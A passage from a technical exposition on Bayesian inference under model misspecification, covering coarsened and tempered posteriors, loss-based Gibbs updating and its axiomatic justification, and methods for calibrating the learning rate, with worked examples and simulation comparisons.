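| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 91 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 99.99 | 500,000 |

Coarsening caps the total evidence at the equivalent of α observations, while a fixed exponent only slows its growth. In the first section's example, the two candidates' KL divergences from the truth differed by 0.001, and standard Bayes favoured one by nearly five hundred million to one after 20,000 observations. With η fixed at 0.5, the odds reach the same level after 40,000 observations, whereas under coarsening with α = 100 they never exceed about 1.1 to one.

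Suppose the coin is fair but the record-keeper writes "heads" for one tail in fifty, so that the recorded share of heads approaches 0.51. Miller and Dunson test whether a coin is fair, giving fairness a prior probability of one half and spreading the other half evenly over all biases. To tolerate errors of about 0.02 in the share, they set α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. Standard Bayes eventually rejects the fair coin, with odds of about two million to one against it after 100,000 tosses. In the coarsened analysis, the probability that the coin is fair levels off at about 96%, because coarsening stops the posterior from becoming narrow enough to rule out 0.5. It doesn't move the estimate back towards 0.5. If the recorded share is 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the probability that the coin is fair falls to about 0.3%.

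### Counting cell populations

Miller and Dunson tried the method on flow cytometry data, which record several properties of each cell in a blood sample and are used to sort the cells into populations. The usual model is a mixture of normal distributions, one per population, but real populations are not normal, so with enough cells standard Bayes fits several normal distributions to each population. In a sample of 23,377 cells where a human expert saw three populations, the standard posterior typically had 13 clusters that each held more than 2% of the cells.

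They chose α = 200 by comparing the results with expert labels on six datasets, then tested that value on six others. A score of 1 means the clusters match the expert's exactly. Standard Bayes scored between 0.45 and 0.62 and averaged 0.53. The coarsened version averaged 0.91 and scored 0.99 or higher on three datasets, including the one with 23,377 cells, where the exponent was below 0.01. Its worst score was 0.67, on a dataset where α = 500 would have given 0.94.

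This is a much larger improvement than SafeBayes achieved on real data. However, Miller and Dunson had labels for tuning α, and their fast algorithm only approximates the tempered posterior. The task also suits the method, since a mixture model given too many cells will always find more clusters. *Coarsened Mixtures of Hierarchical Skew Normal Kernels for Flow and Mass Cytometry* (Gorsky, Chan and Ma, 2024) combines coarsening with cluster shapes that can be skewed, so it is possible to improve the model and discount the data together.

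Without labels to check against, choosing α partly means choosing how much detail to see. Miller and Dunson also modelled the birthweights of 2,379 babies with 71 possible predictors. The standard posterior included about ten of them. At α = 100, which corresponds to tolerating errors of about 45 grams, the tempered posterior typically included only the baby's length. At α = 500, or about 20 grams, it also included the mother's weight and often the length of the pregnancy. Nobody knows which predictors belong in the model, so these results show how α affects the selection but not which value is best.

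### The price of a cap

If the model is exactly right, any coarsening wastes data. Too much coarsening makes the uncertainty too large and biases the analysis towards simple models, which Miller and Dunson regard as the main disadvantages. The cap also applies to every question, including those that the distortion doesn't affect.

Another drawback is that the prior keeps influencing the posterior, however much data there is. Under standard conditions, a posterior becomes a narrow normal curve around the best-fitting parameter as data accumulate. Ray and colleagues prove that a tempered posterior does this only if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, but a coarsened exponent shrinks at the rate 1/n.

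Updating in batches fails too. With α = 100, 10,000 observations count as 99 if the analyst uses them all at once. If the analyst coarsens two batches of 5,000 separately, each counts as 98, for a total of 196. The coarsened posterior is still a belief posterior in the sense of the first section, because it comes from conditioning a probability model on a definite event. But that event concerns the whole dataset, so one can't build it from separate events for each part.

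### A prior on the size of the error

A Bayesian might prefer to model the error explicitly. Suppose n readings of a quantity θ share an unknown bias, which has a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². Each reading also has independent noise with variance σ². The average reading then has variance σ²/n + τ² around θ. A model without the bias would give only σ²/n, and the exponent on its likelihood that corrects the variance is again α/(α + n), now with α = σ²/τ². If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the bias has one of 0.1, α is 100.

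In this case tempering is ordinary Bayesian inference in a better model, and α has a concrete meaning. The model also connects coarsening with correlated data, because a shared bias makes all n readings correlated. But the analyst has to know how large the bias might be, and can't estimate this from the readings because they all have the same bias.

When there are several sources of data, their disagreement gives some indication of how wrong the model is. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024) study models with more equations than unknowns, so if the model is wrong, usually no parameter values satisfy every equation. They assume the analyst knows the distribution of the data exactly, which removes sampling noise, and place a prior on how far the equations are from holding. The priors they consider treat errors of a given size as equally plausible in every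 direction.

They find that the posterior settles on the pseudo-true parameter only if the prior implies that the misspecification is negligible. Even then, a seemingly small change to the prior can make this result fail. This casts doubt on treating the pseudo-true parameter as the target, as much of the theory of tempering does. It can be the right target, as it was in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, but that choice needs to be justified in each case.

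Suppose two scales weigh the same object so many times that random noise averages out. If they read 10 and 12 kilograms, the pseudo-true weight, giving both scales equal importance, is 11. If they read 10 and 20, it is 15. A standard posterior with a fixed noise variance would be equally narrow in both cases. Andrews and colleagues propose intervals whose width is proportional to the misfit, so they would be five times wider for the second pair. These intervals cover the true value at the stated rate, averaged over any prior in the class, however large the error is.

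An alternative is to put a fixed bound on the total error and keep every weight that satisfies it, but this makes the analyst more certain when the scales disagree more. If the sum of the two squared errors can't exceed 60, the first pair allows any weight within 5.4 kilograms of 11, while the second allows only those within 2.2 kilograms of 15. A tempered posterior with a preset exponent doesn't narrow when the fit is poor, but it doesn't widen either.

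### How close tempering comes to the right posterior

Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, ask which exponent brings the reported posterior closest to the one a correct model would give. They measure closeness by the average KL(correct posterior ‖ reported posterior). The analyst thinks the model is probably right but assigns some probability π to its being wrong, in which case its pseudo-true parameter would differ from the true one by δ.

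With one parameter, unit noise variance and normal posteriors of equal width at η = 1, this average is

½ × (η − 1 − log η + ηnπδ²)

The first three terms are the cost of tempering a correct posterior, and they are smallest at η = 1. The last is the cost of being confidently wrong, which grows with η. Setting the derivative to zero gives

η = 1/(1 + nπδ²)

This is below one whenever π and δ are not zero. Avella Medina and colleagues prove a version for several parameters, assuming that π shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If π stays fixed instead, the formula above is the coarsening exponent with α = 1/(πδ²).

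For example, with 400 observations, a 1% chance that the model is wrong and a δ of 0.5, the best exponent is 1/2, which lowers the average divergence from 0.50 to 0.35. The advantage grows with the error because the divergence increases linearly with πδ² for the standard posterior but only logarithmically for the best tempered one. If δ² were a hundred times larger, the best exponent would lower the average divergence from 50 to 2.3.

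These averages don't show how little tempering helps when the model is wrong. In the example with η = 1/2, the true value is then about 7 posterior standard deviations from the centre, compared with 10 for standard Bayes, so either posterior would practically rule it out. The exponent is a compromise between the cases where the model is right and where it is wrong, and it stays fairly high because the model is probably right.

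The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Avella Medina and colleagues use the direction that heavily penalizes a reported posterior for giving almost no probability to the truth. In the other direction, the best exponent in the same normal example is η = 1, because the penalty for a misplaced center no longer depends on the reported width. Their choice is reasonable for someone worried about overconfidence, but it partly builds in the preference for wider posteriors that the theorem seems to justify. Using the formula also requires knowing π and δ, and anyone who knew δ could simply correct the estimate.

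### Convergence under fewer conditions

Another line of theory first assumed that the model is correct. Avella Medina and colleagues list Barron and Cover (1991) among several people who independently proposed weakening the likelihood. *Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) credits Walker and Hjort (2001) with showing that tempered posteriors converge on the truth, and Zhang (2006) with showing how fast they converge.

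Suppose a coin is fair and we compare the candidate θ = 0.8 with the truth. For one toss, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, so it averages exactly one. After 100 tosses the ratio is nearly always tiny, but it still averages one because on rare occasions it is enormous. With enough bad candidates, as in the regression with 50 inputs, some may have enormous ratios by chance at any time, so proofs for standard Bayes must limit how complex the set of candidates is.

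With η = 1/2, the ratio averages 0.949 per toss and 0.005 over 100 tosses. The expected total weight of the bad candidates is the sum of such averages, each multiplied by the candidate's prior probability, so it is small however many bad candidates there are. The prior then only needs to give enough probability to candidates near the truth. *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang, 2016) proves that when the model is correct, this condition alone guarantees convergence for every η below one. The paper cites a known example in which the model is correct and the prior meets this condition, but the standard posterior moves to distributions a fixed distance from the truth, while the tempered posterior converges.

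The guarantee gives little guidance on how far to lower the exponent η, since it holds even at 0.99. The error bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − η), which is 2 at η = 0.5 and 100 at η = 0.99. But Bhattacharya and colleagues also show that, for fixed data, the tempered posterior approaches the standard one as η approaches one. So where standard Bayes works well, the growth in this factor must come largely from the method of proof.

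They extend the theorem to wrong models, with convergence to the pseudo-true parameter. The extension still requires the central condition from the previous section, that the averages of the powered likelihood ratio not exceed one. This condition holds for every η below one if the model contains all mixtures of its members. Ordinary regression models don't contain all such mixtures, so the upper limit on η can be lower for them.

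## Updating with a loss function in place of a likelihood

Tempering changes how much a likelihood counts, but sometimes the likelihood itself is unsuitable. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the median income in a town from five sampled incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 135 thousand dollars. The sample median is 30, but a normal model with a flat prior would centre the posterior for the median on the sample mean, 50, because a normal distribution's median equals its mean. A smaller exponent on the likelihood would widen that posterior without moving its centre.

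The median can be defined without a model, as the number θ with the smallest average distance |θ − x| from the members of the population. Raising θ slightly increases its distance from everyone below it and decreases its distance from everyone above it by the same amount, so the average is smallest when half the population is on each side. Bissiri and colleagues therefore treat the distance as a loss, start from a prior for the median itself, and multiply that prior by exp(−η × total loss on the data).

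One of them, Holmes, contrasts this with the usual approach in a later talk, *From General Bayesian updating to Martingale Posteriors and back again* (2025). An ordinary Bayesian has to choose a model for the whole distribution, put a prior on its parameters, update, and then work out what the result implies about the median. Beliefs about a median are hard to turn into beliefs about a model's parameters, and the answer is only as good as the model.

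### Dollars and cents

Holmes's example has five children who are 120, 125, 130, 135 and 140 cm tall. To express the loss in money, suppose a furniture maker builds chairs for the median child, and each centimetre between θ and a child's height costs 10 cents. The prior assigns probability 1/5 to each height.

| Candidate median | Total loss | Posterior, loss in dollars, η = 1 | Posterior, loss in cents, η = 1 | Posterior, loss in cents, η = 0.01 |
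|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 cm | $5.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 125 cm | $3.50 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 130 cm | $3.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 135 cm | $3.50 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 140 cm | $5.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

With the loss measured in dollars, the odds of 130 against 125 are exp(0.5), or about 1.6 to one. Measuring it in cents changes the odds to exp(50), more than a billion billion to one, although the children and the chairs are the same. Dividing η by 100 restores the original posterior.

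Someone who only wants the best single value can ignore the units, because 130 has the lowest loss in either currency. Martin and Syring (2022) point out in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* that the scale does matter for the posterior, because the update balances the loss against the prior. A likelihood's scale is already fixed, since the probabilities of all possible data must add up to one.

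The choice of η can have a large effect in practice. Bissiri and colleagues grouped 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in the 18 presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. They put a prior on the possible groupings and used squared distance from each group's average as the loss, with no probability model for the votes. They set η to 0.0012 using a rule of thumb that gave 0.0036 under a different setting. They describe the rule as quite stable, but tripling η cubes the factor by which the data favour one grouping over another, so 10 to one becomes 1,000 to one.

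### Why the update has to be exponential

Bissiri and colleagues mainly require that updating in two batches give the same result as updating once on all the data. Many plausible rules fail this requirement. Suppose an analyst multiplies the prior by 1/(1 + loss). Two observations with a loss of 1 each give a factor of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if used one at a time, but 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 if used both at once. Multiplying by exp(−loss) meets the requirement because exp(−1) × exp(−1) = exp(−2).

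Batching alone does not force the exponential form. Bissiri and Walker (2018), in *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*, give a short proof for finite sets of candidates that uses five assumptions:

- The posterior depends only on the prior and the losses, through the same rule for every set of candidates.
- Updating on two independent pieces of information in turn is the same as updating once on the sum of their losses.
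- A candidate with infinite loss drops out, and the others update as if it had never been included.
- If some candidates' losses rise and the rest stay the same, the total probability of those candidates falls.
- A loss that is equal for all candidates leaves the prior unchanged.

In the proof, the second and fifth assumptions together imply that adding a constant to every loss does not change the posterior. The posterior odds for two candidates are therefore a function φ(l, t) of only their loss difference l and prior odds t.

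1. With three candidates A, B and C, the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. This must hold before and after the update.
2. If B and C have the same loss, the odds s between them do not change. Therefore φ(l, t × s) = φ(l, t) × s, which means that the posterior odds are the prior odds times some factor g(l).
3. Batching requires g(l + h) = g(l) × g(h).
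4. The only functions that satisfy this and fall as the loss rises are g(l) = exp(−ηl), with η positive.

The proof leaves η free. Bissiri and Walker find this unsurprising, because a loss function has no natural scale.

The proof does not require the information to be a random observation. Bissiri and Walker imagine a bookmaker who has set the odds for a horse race when it starts to rain. To use Bayes' rule, the bookmaker would need the probability of rain given each possible winner, which is an odd thing to estimate when it is already raining. The bookmaker can instead assign a higher loss to the horses that run badly on wet ground.

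For a single observation, this update can be read as Bayes' rule, with exp(−η × loss) as the probability of rain up to a constant, because almost any set of factors can be treated as a likelihood. That reading is constrained only when the same rule has to cover every dataset that could have been observed.

### When the result is ordinary Bayes

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, state that constraint as a theorem. A loss-based update agrees with Bayes' rule, under the same prior and for all possible data, if and only if

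ℓ(θ; x) = −(1/η) × log p_θ(x) + c(x)

where p_θ is a genuine likelihood and c(x) depends on the data but not on θ. The term c(x) has no effect on the posterior because it adds the same amount to every candidate's loss.

We can test whether the update is ordinary Bayes by summing exp(−ηℓ(θ; x)) over all possible data x, or integrating if x is continuous. If the total is finite and the same for every θ, dividing by it gives a likelihood, and the update is ordinary Bayes. If the total varies with θ, adding a term that depends only on the data might still make it constant. The update fails the test only if no such term exists.

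The median passes this test because the integral of exp(−η|θ − x|) over all x is 2/η, whatever the value of θ. Dividing by it gives the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at θ and falls off exponentially on both sides. So the standard example of updating without a likelihood is also ordinary Bayesian updating for anyone who believes that heights follow a Laplace distribution. η then determines how far the analyst assumes children are from the median on average. With the loss in dollars and η = 1, that distance is 10 cm. With the loss in cents and the same η, it is 1 mm, which explains the absurd certainty in the table. The five children are 6 cm from 130 cm on average.

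McAlinn and Takanashi use a scale parameter as an example of failure. Suppose the observations y have mean zero, the analyst wants their standard deviation σ, and the loss is y²/(2σ²). This looks like the normal log-likelihood but lacks its log σ term, so a larger σ gives a lower loss whatever the data are. The integral over y is proportional to σ, and no term that depends only on the data can correct it.

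For example, suppose the squares of ten observations average 4, and σ is 1, 2 or 4 with equal prior probability. The normal model gives σ = 2 a posterior probability of 96%, while the loss-based update with η = 1 gives σ = 4 a probability of 98%. The normal model would produce the same posterior as the loss-based update only if the prior favoured σ = 4 over σ = 2 by 1,024 to one, or by over a million to one with 20 observations. No fixed prior can reproduce the loss-based update, because the required ratio grows with the amount of data.

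The theorem also covers tempered likelihoods. If ℓ is a negative log-likelihood, the update is ordinary Bayes at η = 1, but at any other η the powered likelihood has to pass the test again. A normal model with known variance σ² passes, because the power turns it into a normal model with variance σ²/η. The coin from the first section fails at η = 0.5, because the factors for heads and tails add up to 1.41 when θ = 0.5 but to 1.34 when θ = 0.8. This is why the two ways of predicting two heads in a row gave different answers. The double entries pass, because only identical pairs can occur and the two square roots multiply to the correct probability.

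### Beliefs and decisions

McAlinn and Takanashi use the theorem to separate belief posteriors from decision posteriors. The classical argument for belief posteriors starts with Leonard Savage's 1954 result that anyone whose choices under uncertainty satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility under some probability distribution. If plans made in advance must also remain best when information arrives, the distribution has to change by Bayes' rule.

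In a decision posterior, the analyst chooses the probabilities after seeing the data, and the "prior" is a default that need not express anyone's beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi describe generalized Bayes as "a model of how you choose under an explicitly specified loss". They accept that such a rule can be coherent, since it passes the batching test, but coherence does not make it a conditional belief. The coarsened posterior in the previous section, by contrast, was a conditional belief but failed the batching test.

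The distinction matters when analysts compare models. Bayesians often do this with the marginal likelihood, which is also the constant that normalizes the posterior. In the example with the five heights, this constant is 0.025 with the loss in dollars. Suppose a second analyst subtracts $3.00, the smallest total, from every candidate's loss. The posterior is identical, but the constant becomes 0.50. If both analysts compared this constant with the one from a rival loss, their "evidence" would differ by a factor of 20 solely because of the subtraction. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing predictive performance instead.

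Their objection does not apply to ratios that use the same loss on both sides, because a term that depends only on the data cancels. Bissiri and colleagues computed "general Bayes factors" of this kind for genetic markers in 918 colon cancer patients, comparing the hypothesis that a marker affects survival with the hypothesis that it does not. These ratios still depend on η, which they set to 1 because the loss came from a partial likelihood, a standard tool in survival analysis that uses only the order of events.

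### What singles out the KL penalty

If the result is a decision, it needs a different justification. The first section derived the exponential update by minimizing average loss plus a KL penalty for leaving the prior, but it took the KL penalty as given. McAlinn and Takanashi derive it from four axioms about how an analyst ranks distributions over θ:

- The ranking is complete and consistent, and does not jump when distributions are mixed in slightly different proportions.
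- Other things being equal, a lower average loss is better.
- Updating on independent batches in turn agrees with updating on them together.
- If a problem consists of two independent parts, with separate baselines and losses that add, the best distribution treats the parts as independent, and the ranking within one part does not depend on the other.

They also assume that the analyst minimizes average loss plus a penalty for departing from the baseline, and that this penalty is an f-divergence, which averages a convex function of the ratio between the new probabilities and the baseline ones. They acknowledge in the paper's supplement that much of the argument depends on these two assumptions.

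The fourth axiom, separability, narrows the f-divergences to KL. It implies that the penalty for two independent changes is the sum of the separate penalties. Suppose two independent yes-or-no choices each move from 50/50 to 90/10. The KL penalty is 0.37 for each and 0.74 for both. The chi-squared divergence, another common f-divergence, is 0.64 for each but 1.69 for both, so the penalty for changing one choice would depend on how far the other had moved. The reverse KL divergence, which swaps the new distribution and the baseline, is also an additive f-divergence, at 0.51 for each choice and 1.02 for both, contrary to McAlinn and Takanashi's conclusion that KL is the only one, apart from a constant factor. The axiom's other requirement, that the best distribution treat the two parts as independent, excludes reverse KL. Under a reverse KL penalty, the best distribution is proportional to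 the baseline divided by the sum of a constant and the total loss, which does not split into one factor for each part.

Separability is unreasonable when the parts interact. McAlinn and Takanashi list global constraints, ranking losses, dependent time series and networks as examples. If two hospital wards share one stock of a drug, a good plan for one depends on the plan for the other. The axiom can also fail even when the losses add across the parts. A hospital might tolerate a departure from its usual protocol in one ward but not in two at once, so the penalty for departing in both is not the sum of the penalties for each. A KL penalty may still be a convenient modelling choice in such cases, but the axioms do not support it.

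### Why randomize at all?

A decision posterior spreads probability over several options, which the usual theory of rational choice never requires. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility include independence, under which mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportions does not change which is better. McAlinn and Takanashi apply these axioms to distributions over θ. The value of a distribution is then the average value of the options in it, so randomizing can tie with the best single option if several are equally good, but cannot beat it.

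In the height example, choosing 130 costs $3.00 on the five children, while drawing from the posterior in the dollar column costs $3.46 on average. An expected-utility maximizer who cares only about this cost chooses 130.

The KL penalty reverses the ranking. The spread-out posterior has a penalty of 0.24, for a total of 3.70, while putting all the probability on 130 has a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 4.61. The penalty depends on the whole distribution, so this preference is not an average over the options. Economists have used similar penalties to represent caution about a model or the effort of processing information, so the preference need not be irrational. But the analyst needs a reason for it other than low expected loss.

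Belief posteriors don't face this difficulty. A person can be unsure whether the median is 125 or 130 and still build all the chairs to one size. Under expected utility, there is never a strict need to randomize the choice, but the belief that guides it can still be uncertain.

### The case for calling it a belief

Bissiri and colleagues call their posterior a "valid coherent representation of subjective uncertainty" about the value that minimizes the expected loss, not just a decision rule or an approximation. They argue that the population has a median whether or not anyone can model the population, that an analyst can have beliefs about this median, and that the data are relevant to it. They conclude that there must be a correct way to update these beliefs, and that the coherence requirements allow only the exponential update.

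This reading is still common. *A Composite Bayesian Risk--Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) describes the prior as beliefs about the minimizer of an expected loss and the Gibbs posterior as the update of those beliefs. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, also speak of updating beliefs about parameters. But when they use the loss to weight the possible outcomes of an experiment, they say the weights reflect how much the experimenter trusts each outcome, which need not match how likely it seems.

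The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the update depends only on the losses and the prior for the median. Bissiri and Walker defend it by arguing that nothing else is available, but an ordinary Bayesian would usually also have beliefs about how widely heights vary. If one person thinks the five children are all the same age and another thinks they range from six to twelve, the two should learn different amounts from the same heights, even if they have the same prior for the median.

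The batching requirement is also stronger than it looks, because a Bayesian who is unsure about the spread satisfies it only for beliefs about the median and the spread together. The Bayesian learns about the spread from the first batch, and this affects how much the second batch counts. The belief about the median after the first batch doesn't record this information, so no rule that takes only that belief and the new losses can always reach the Bayesian's final answer.

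Under fairly general conditions, the loss-based posterior concentrates on its intended target, the true median, as data accumulate, whatever the shape of the population, while the normal model of incomes converges on the mean. The loss-based result holds for any fixed positive η, so it doesn't establish how confident the analyst should be after five observations, and the posterior's location is therefore much better justified than its width.

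Martin and Syring avoid the dispute over beliefs. They accept the coherence argument but do not find it compelling by itself. They consider a Gibbs posterior useful only if its conclusions are reliable in repeated use, for example if its 95% regions contain the true minimizer about 95% of the time. Achieving this requires calibrating η. They also mention a common view in machine learning that the posterior is just a convenient way to draw values of θ with low loss.

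Holmes has since become more interested in methods that do not need η. In his account, uncertainty about the median comes from the children nobody has measured, so an analyst can simulate them and compute the median of the completed population. The simplest version, the Bayesian bootstrap, draws the next child's height at random from the five measured heights, adds it to the pool, draws again from the larger pool, and continues indefinitely. Over many such simulations, the median is 120, 125, 130, 135 and 140 cm with probabilities of about 6%, 25%, 38%, 25% and 6%. This is close to the dollar column in the table, but only because a cost of 10 cents per centimetre happened to suit these data. The bootstrap also unrealistically assumes that every unmeasured child is exactly as tall as one of the five.

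## How the learning rate is chosen, and how much the choice matters

Statisticians have proposed many rules for choosing η from the data. On the same data, these rules can give values that differ by a factor of a hundred, because they are designed for different goals. Some are designed to make the posterior's width match the estimate's real error, and others to predict new observations well. A model with one unknown is enough to show how different these goals are.

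### One unknown mean and two wrong variances

Suppose an analyst measures a quantity θ 100 times, assumes normal noise with variance 1 and uses a flat prior. The posterior is centred on the sample mean and has variance 1/(100η). If the noise really has variance s², the sample mean varies from one dataset to the next with variance s²/100. The two variances match when

η = 1/s²

A real variance of 4 gives η = 1/4, and a real variance of 1/4 gives η = 4, so η should be lowered when the model understates the variance and raised when it overstates it. At η = 1, the nominal 95% interval contains θ only 67% of the time when the real variance is 4, but more than 99.9% of the time when it is 1/4. In the latter case the interval is already twice as wide as it should be, and an analyst who lowered η as a precaution would widen it further.

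### Matching the variability of the estimate

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, extend this matching to other losses. Their bootstrap gives the observations random weights, finds the θ with the lowest weighted loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting estimates measures uncertainty without relying on the model. They then choose η so that, in large samples, the Gibbs posterior has the same Fisher information as the bootstrap distribution. For a single parameter, this amounts to matching the variances.

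The calculation needs two numbers. C is the curvature of the average loss at its minimum, and G is the variance, across observations, of the slope of the loss there. In large samples,

posterior variance ≈ 1/(ηnC)

variance of the estimate ≈ G/(nC²)

so the rule is η = C/G. In the example, the loss is (x − θ)²/2, so C is 1 and G is s². For the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, C equals G and the rule gives η = 1.

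This also solves the problem of dollars and cents from the previous section. With the loss in dollars, each child's height contributes a slope of plus or minus 0.10, so G is 0.01. C is 0.20 times the density of heights at the median. That density is about 0.05 per centimetre if heights are normal with the five children's standard deviation, so C is about 0.01 and η is about 1. With the loss in cents, C is 100 times larger and G is 10,000 times larger, so η is about 0.01 and the posterior is the same.

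With several parameters, a single exponent usually can't match every variance. Suppose two parameters have the same curvature, but matching the variance requires η = 1/4 for the first and η = 4 for the second. The rule of Lyddon and colleagues takes the average, about 2.1, which makes the first parameter's interval almost three times too narrow. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) derives a family of similar formulas. The simplest one gives 0.47 here and never gives a larger η than Lyddon and colleagues' rule.

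*Location--Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) avoids the compromise by shifting and stretching the posterior after fitting it. The stretch can differ between directions, and in large samples the corrected regions have the right coverage for every η in a range.

### Matching the coverage of credible regions

Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, aim directly at coverage. They want a 95% region to contain the pseudo-true parameter in 95% of datasets. Since the analyst has only one dataset, their algorithm, generalized posterior calibration (GPC), treats it as if it were the whole population:

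1. Compute the best-fitting θ on the real data, and pick a starting η.
2. Draw many new datasets of the same size from the real data, with replacement.
3. Compute the 95% region for each new dataset at the current η.
4. Count how many of these regions contain the θ from step 1.
5. Raise η if the share is above 95%, lower it if the share is below, and repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

The algorithm outputs one η for the chosen region and level. It took less than five seconds in an example with 100 observations and 200 resampled datasets, but it can be slow for models that are hard to fit. Onizuka also objects that an analyst who wants both 90% and 95% regions may get two different posteriors. Wu and Martin note that the algorithm has not been formally proved to achieve the right coverage, although it has done well in simulations.

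Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, gets similar results from two posterior fits, whereas GPC typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 in Tanaka's experiments. The first fit is used to measure how strongly each observation's loss correlates with the quantity of interest, which is enough to estimate how much the answer would vary across datasets. The second uses the corrected η.

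### Matching the information gained

Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, compare how much an analyst learns with how much the model says the analyst should learn. They measure the information gained from an observation by how much it changes the slope of the log density of θ. The measure squares this change and averages it over the prior. Tempering multiplies the change by η, and therefore the information by η². The expected gain on real data then equals the gain expected under the model when

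η = √(average gain if the model were true / average gain on the real data)

with both averages computed at η = 1. In practice, the analyst replaces the true model with the best-fitting one.

In the example with the unknown mean, a prior centred on the true θ with variance τ² gives η = √((1 + τ²)/(s² + τ²)). If τ² is 1, η is 0.63 when the real variance s² is 4, and 1.26 when it is 1/4. Correct coverage needs 1/4 and 4 respectively, so both values differ from one in the right direction but by much too little. If τ² is 100, the values are 0.99 and 1.00, so a vague prior removes nearly all of the correction.

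### Inferring η from held-out data

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, treat η as an unknown with its own prior and posterior. They can't infer it together with θ from the same data, because exp(−η × loss) is not a probability of the data. For instance, if the loss is never negative, η = 0 always maximizes this expression. They therefore fit θ to one part of the data and score each value of η on the rest.

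Their pooled score is the joint probability of all the held-out observations, and is meant for estimating θ. With a lot of held-out data, it favours the η that gives the true θ the highest posterior density. In the example, that η is 1/(100d²), where d is the error of the sample mean. If the real variance is 4, a typical error is 0.2, which gives η = 1/4, but an error of 0.1 gives η = 1. More held-out data doesn't remove this dependence on the chance error in the training data, so the posterior for η stays wide.

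Their product score multiplies the individual probabilities of the held-out observations, and is meant for prediction. The predictive variance is 1 + 1/(100η), so if the real variance is 4, the best η is about 1/300. This gives the predictions the right spread, but only by giving the posterior for θ a standard deviation of 1.7, even though the sample mean is typically off by 0.2. If the real variance is 1/4, the predictions are too wide at any η, so the score usually keeps improving however large η gets.

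| Rule | η if the real variance is 4 | η if the real variance is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance matching | 0.25 | 4 |
| Coverage calibration (GPC) | about 0.25 | about 4 |
| Information matching, τ² = 1 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Pooled score, typical training error | 0.25 | 4 |
| Product score | 0.003 | no upper limit |
| SafeBayes | 1 | 1 |

SafeBayes picks a learning rate of 1 in both cases. With a flat prior, lowering the rate widens the posterior without moving its centre, which only makes a randomly drawn candidate worse, and SafeBayes does not consider rates above 1.

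An analyst with enough held-out data to use the pooled score well could simply estimate θ from those data. Lee and colleagues mostly intend a different use, in which several datasets share a parameter and one of the models is suspect. In that setting, η limits how much that model's data can influence the shared parameter, and at η = 0 they have no influence.

### Wu and Martin's comparison

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with the variance, coverage and information rules. Their first test was to estimate a normal mean with the wrong noise variance, as in the example above. The variance and coverage rules achieved 95% coverage throughout, while coverage under SafeBayes and the information rule fell as the error in the variance grew.

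The ranking changed in the regression described earlier, which has four coefficients and uneven noise. In the most severe case, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 for the lowest 5% of values of the first input, 0.1 for the middle 90% and 1 for the highest 5%. The table shows the average η over 1,000 simulated datasets and how often the 95% regions contained all four true coefficients.

| Rule | η, 100 observations | Coverage | η, 400 observations | Coverage |
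|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration (GPC) | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Information matching | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Variance matching | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Variance matching did worst, probably because it had too few observations to estimate the slopes' variances well. By a rough calculation from the design, the exponent should be about a quarter for the first input's coefficient and about one for the others, so with enough data the rule would give an average below one. Its exponent did fall from 2.45 to 1.25 as the number of observations rose from 100 to 400.

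In the mildest version of this regression, all four rules chose exponents near one and had coverage between 89% and 95%. Heavy-tailed noise that did not depend on the inputs caused little trouble either, except that variance matching again chose exponents that were too large. GPC was the most reliable rule overall, but Wu and Martin judged the rules mainly by coverage, which GPC is designed to achieve.

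Tanaka later found a similar pattern in a regression with uneven noise and 800 observations. Coverage was 26% for SafeBayes, 68% for the rule of Lyddon and colleagues, 95% for GPC and 96% for Tanaka's method. A version of Onizuka's formula weighted towards the quantity of interest also reached 96%. Variance matching can therefore work as well as GPC when tuned to a single quantity, but the resulting η may be wrong for others.

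No rule for choosing the learning rate η could correct the logistic regression that put the threshold for feeling better in the wrong place. Wu and Martin then replaced the logistic model with a loss that counts how many patients a threshold misclassifies. In the same worst case with 400 observations, GPC set η to 0.23, and its intervals contained the right threshold 96% of the time, up from 24% with the logistic model. SafeBayes set η to 0.97, and its intervals contained the right threshold 62% of the time, but its point estimate had less than half the mean squared error of GPC's. The new loss corrected the target, but choosing η then meant trading interval coverage against the accuracy of the estimate.

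### Why predictions often barely depend on η

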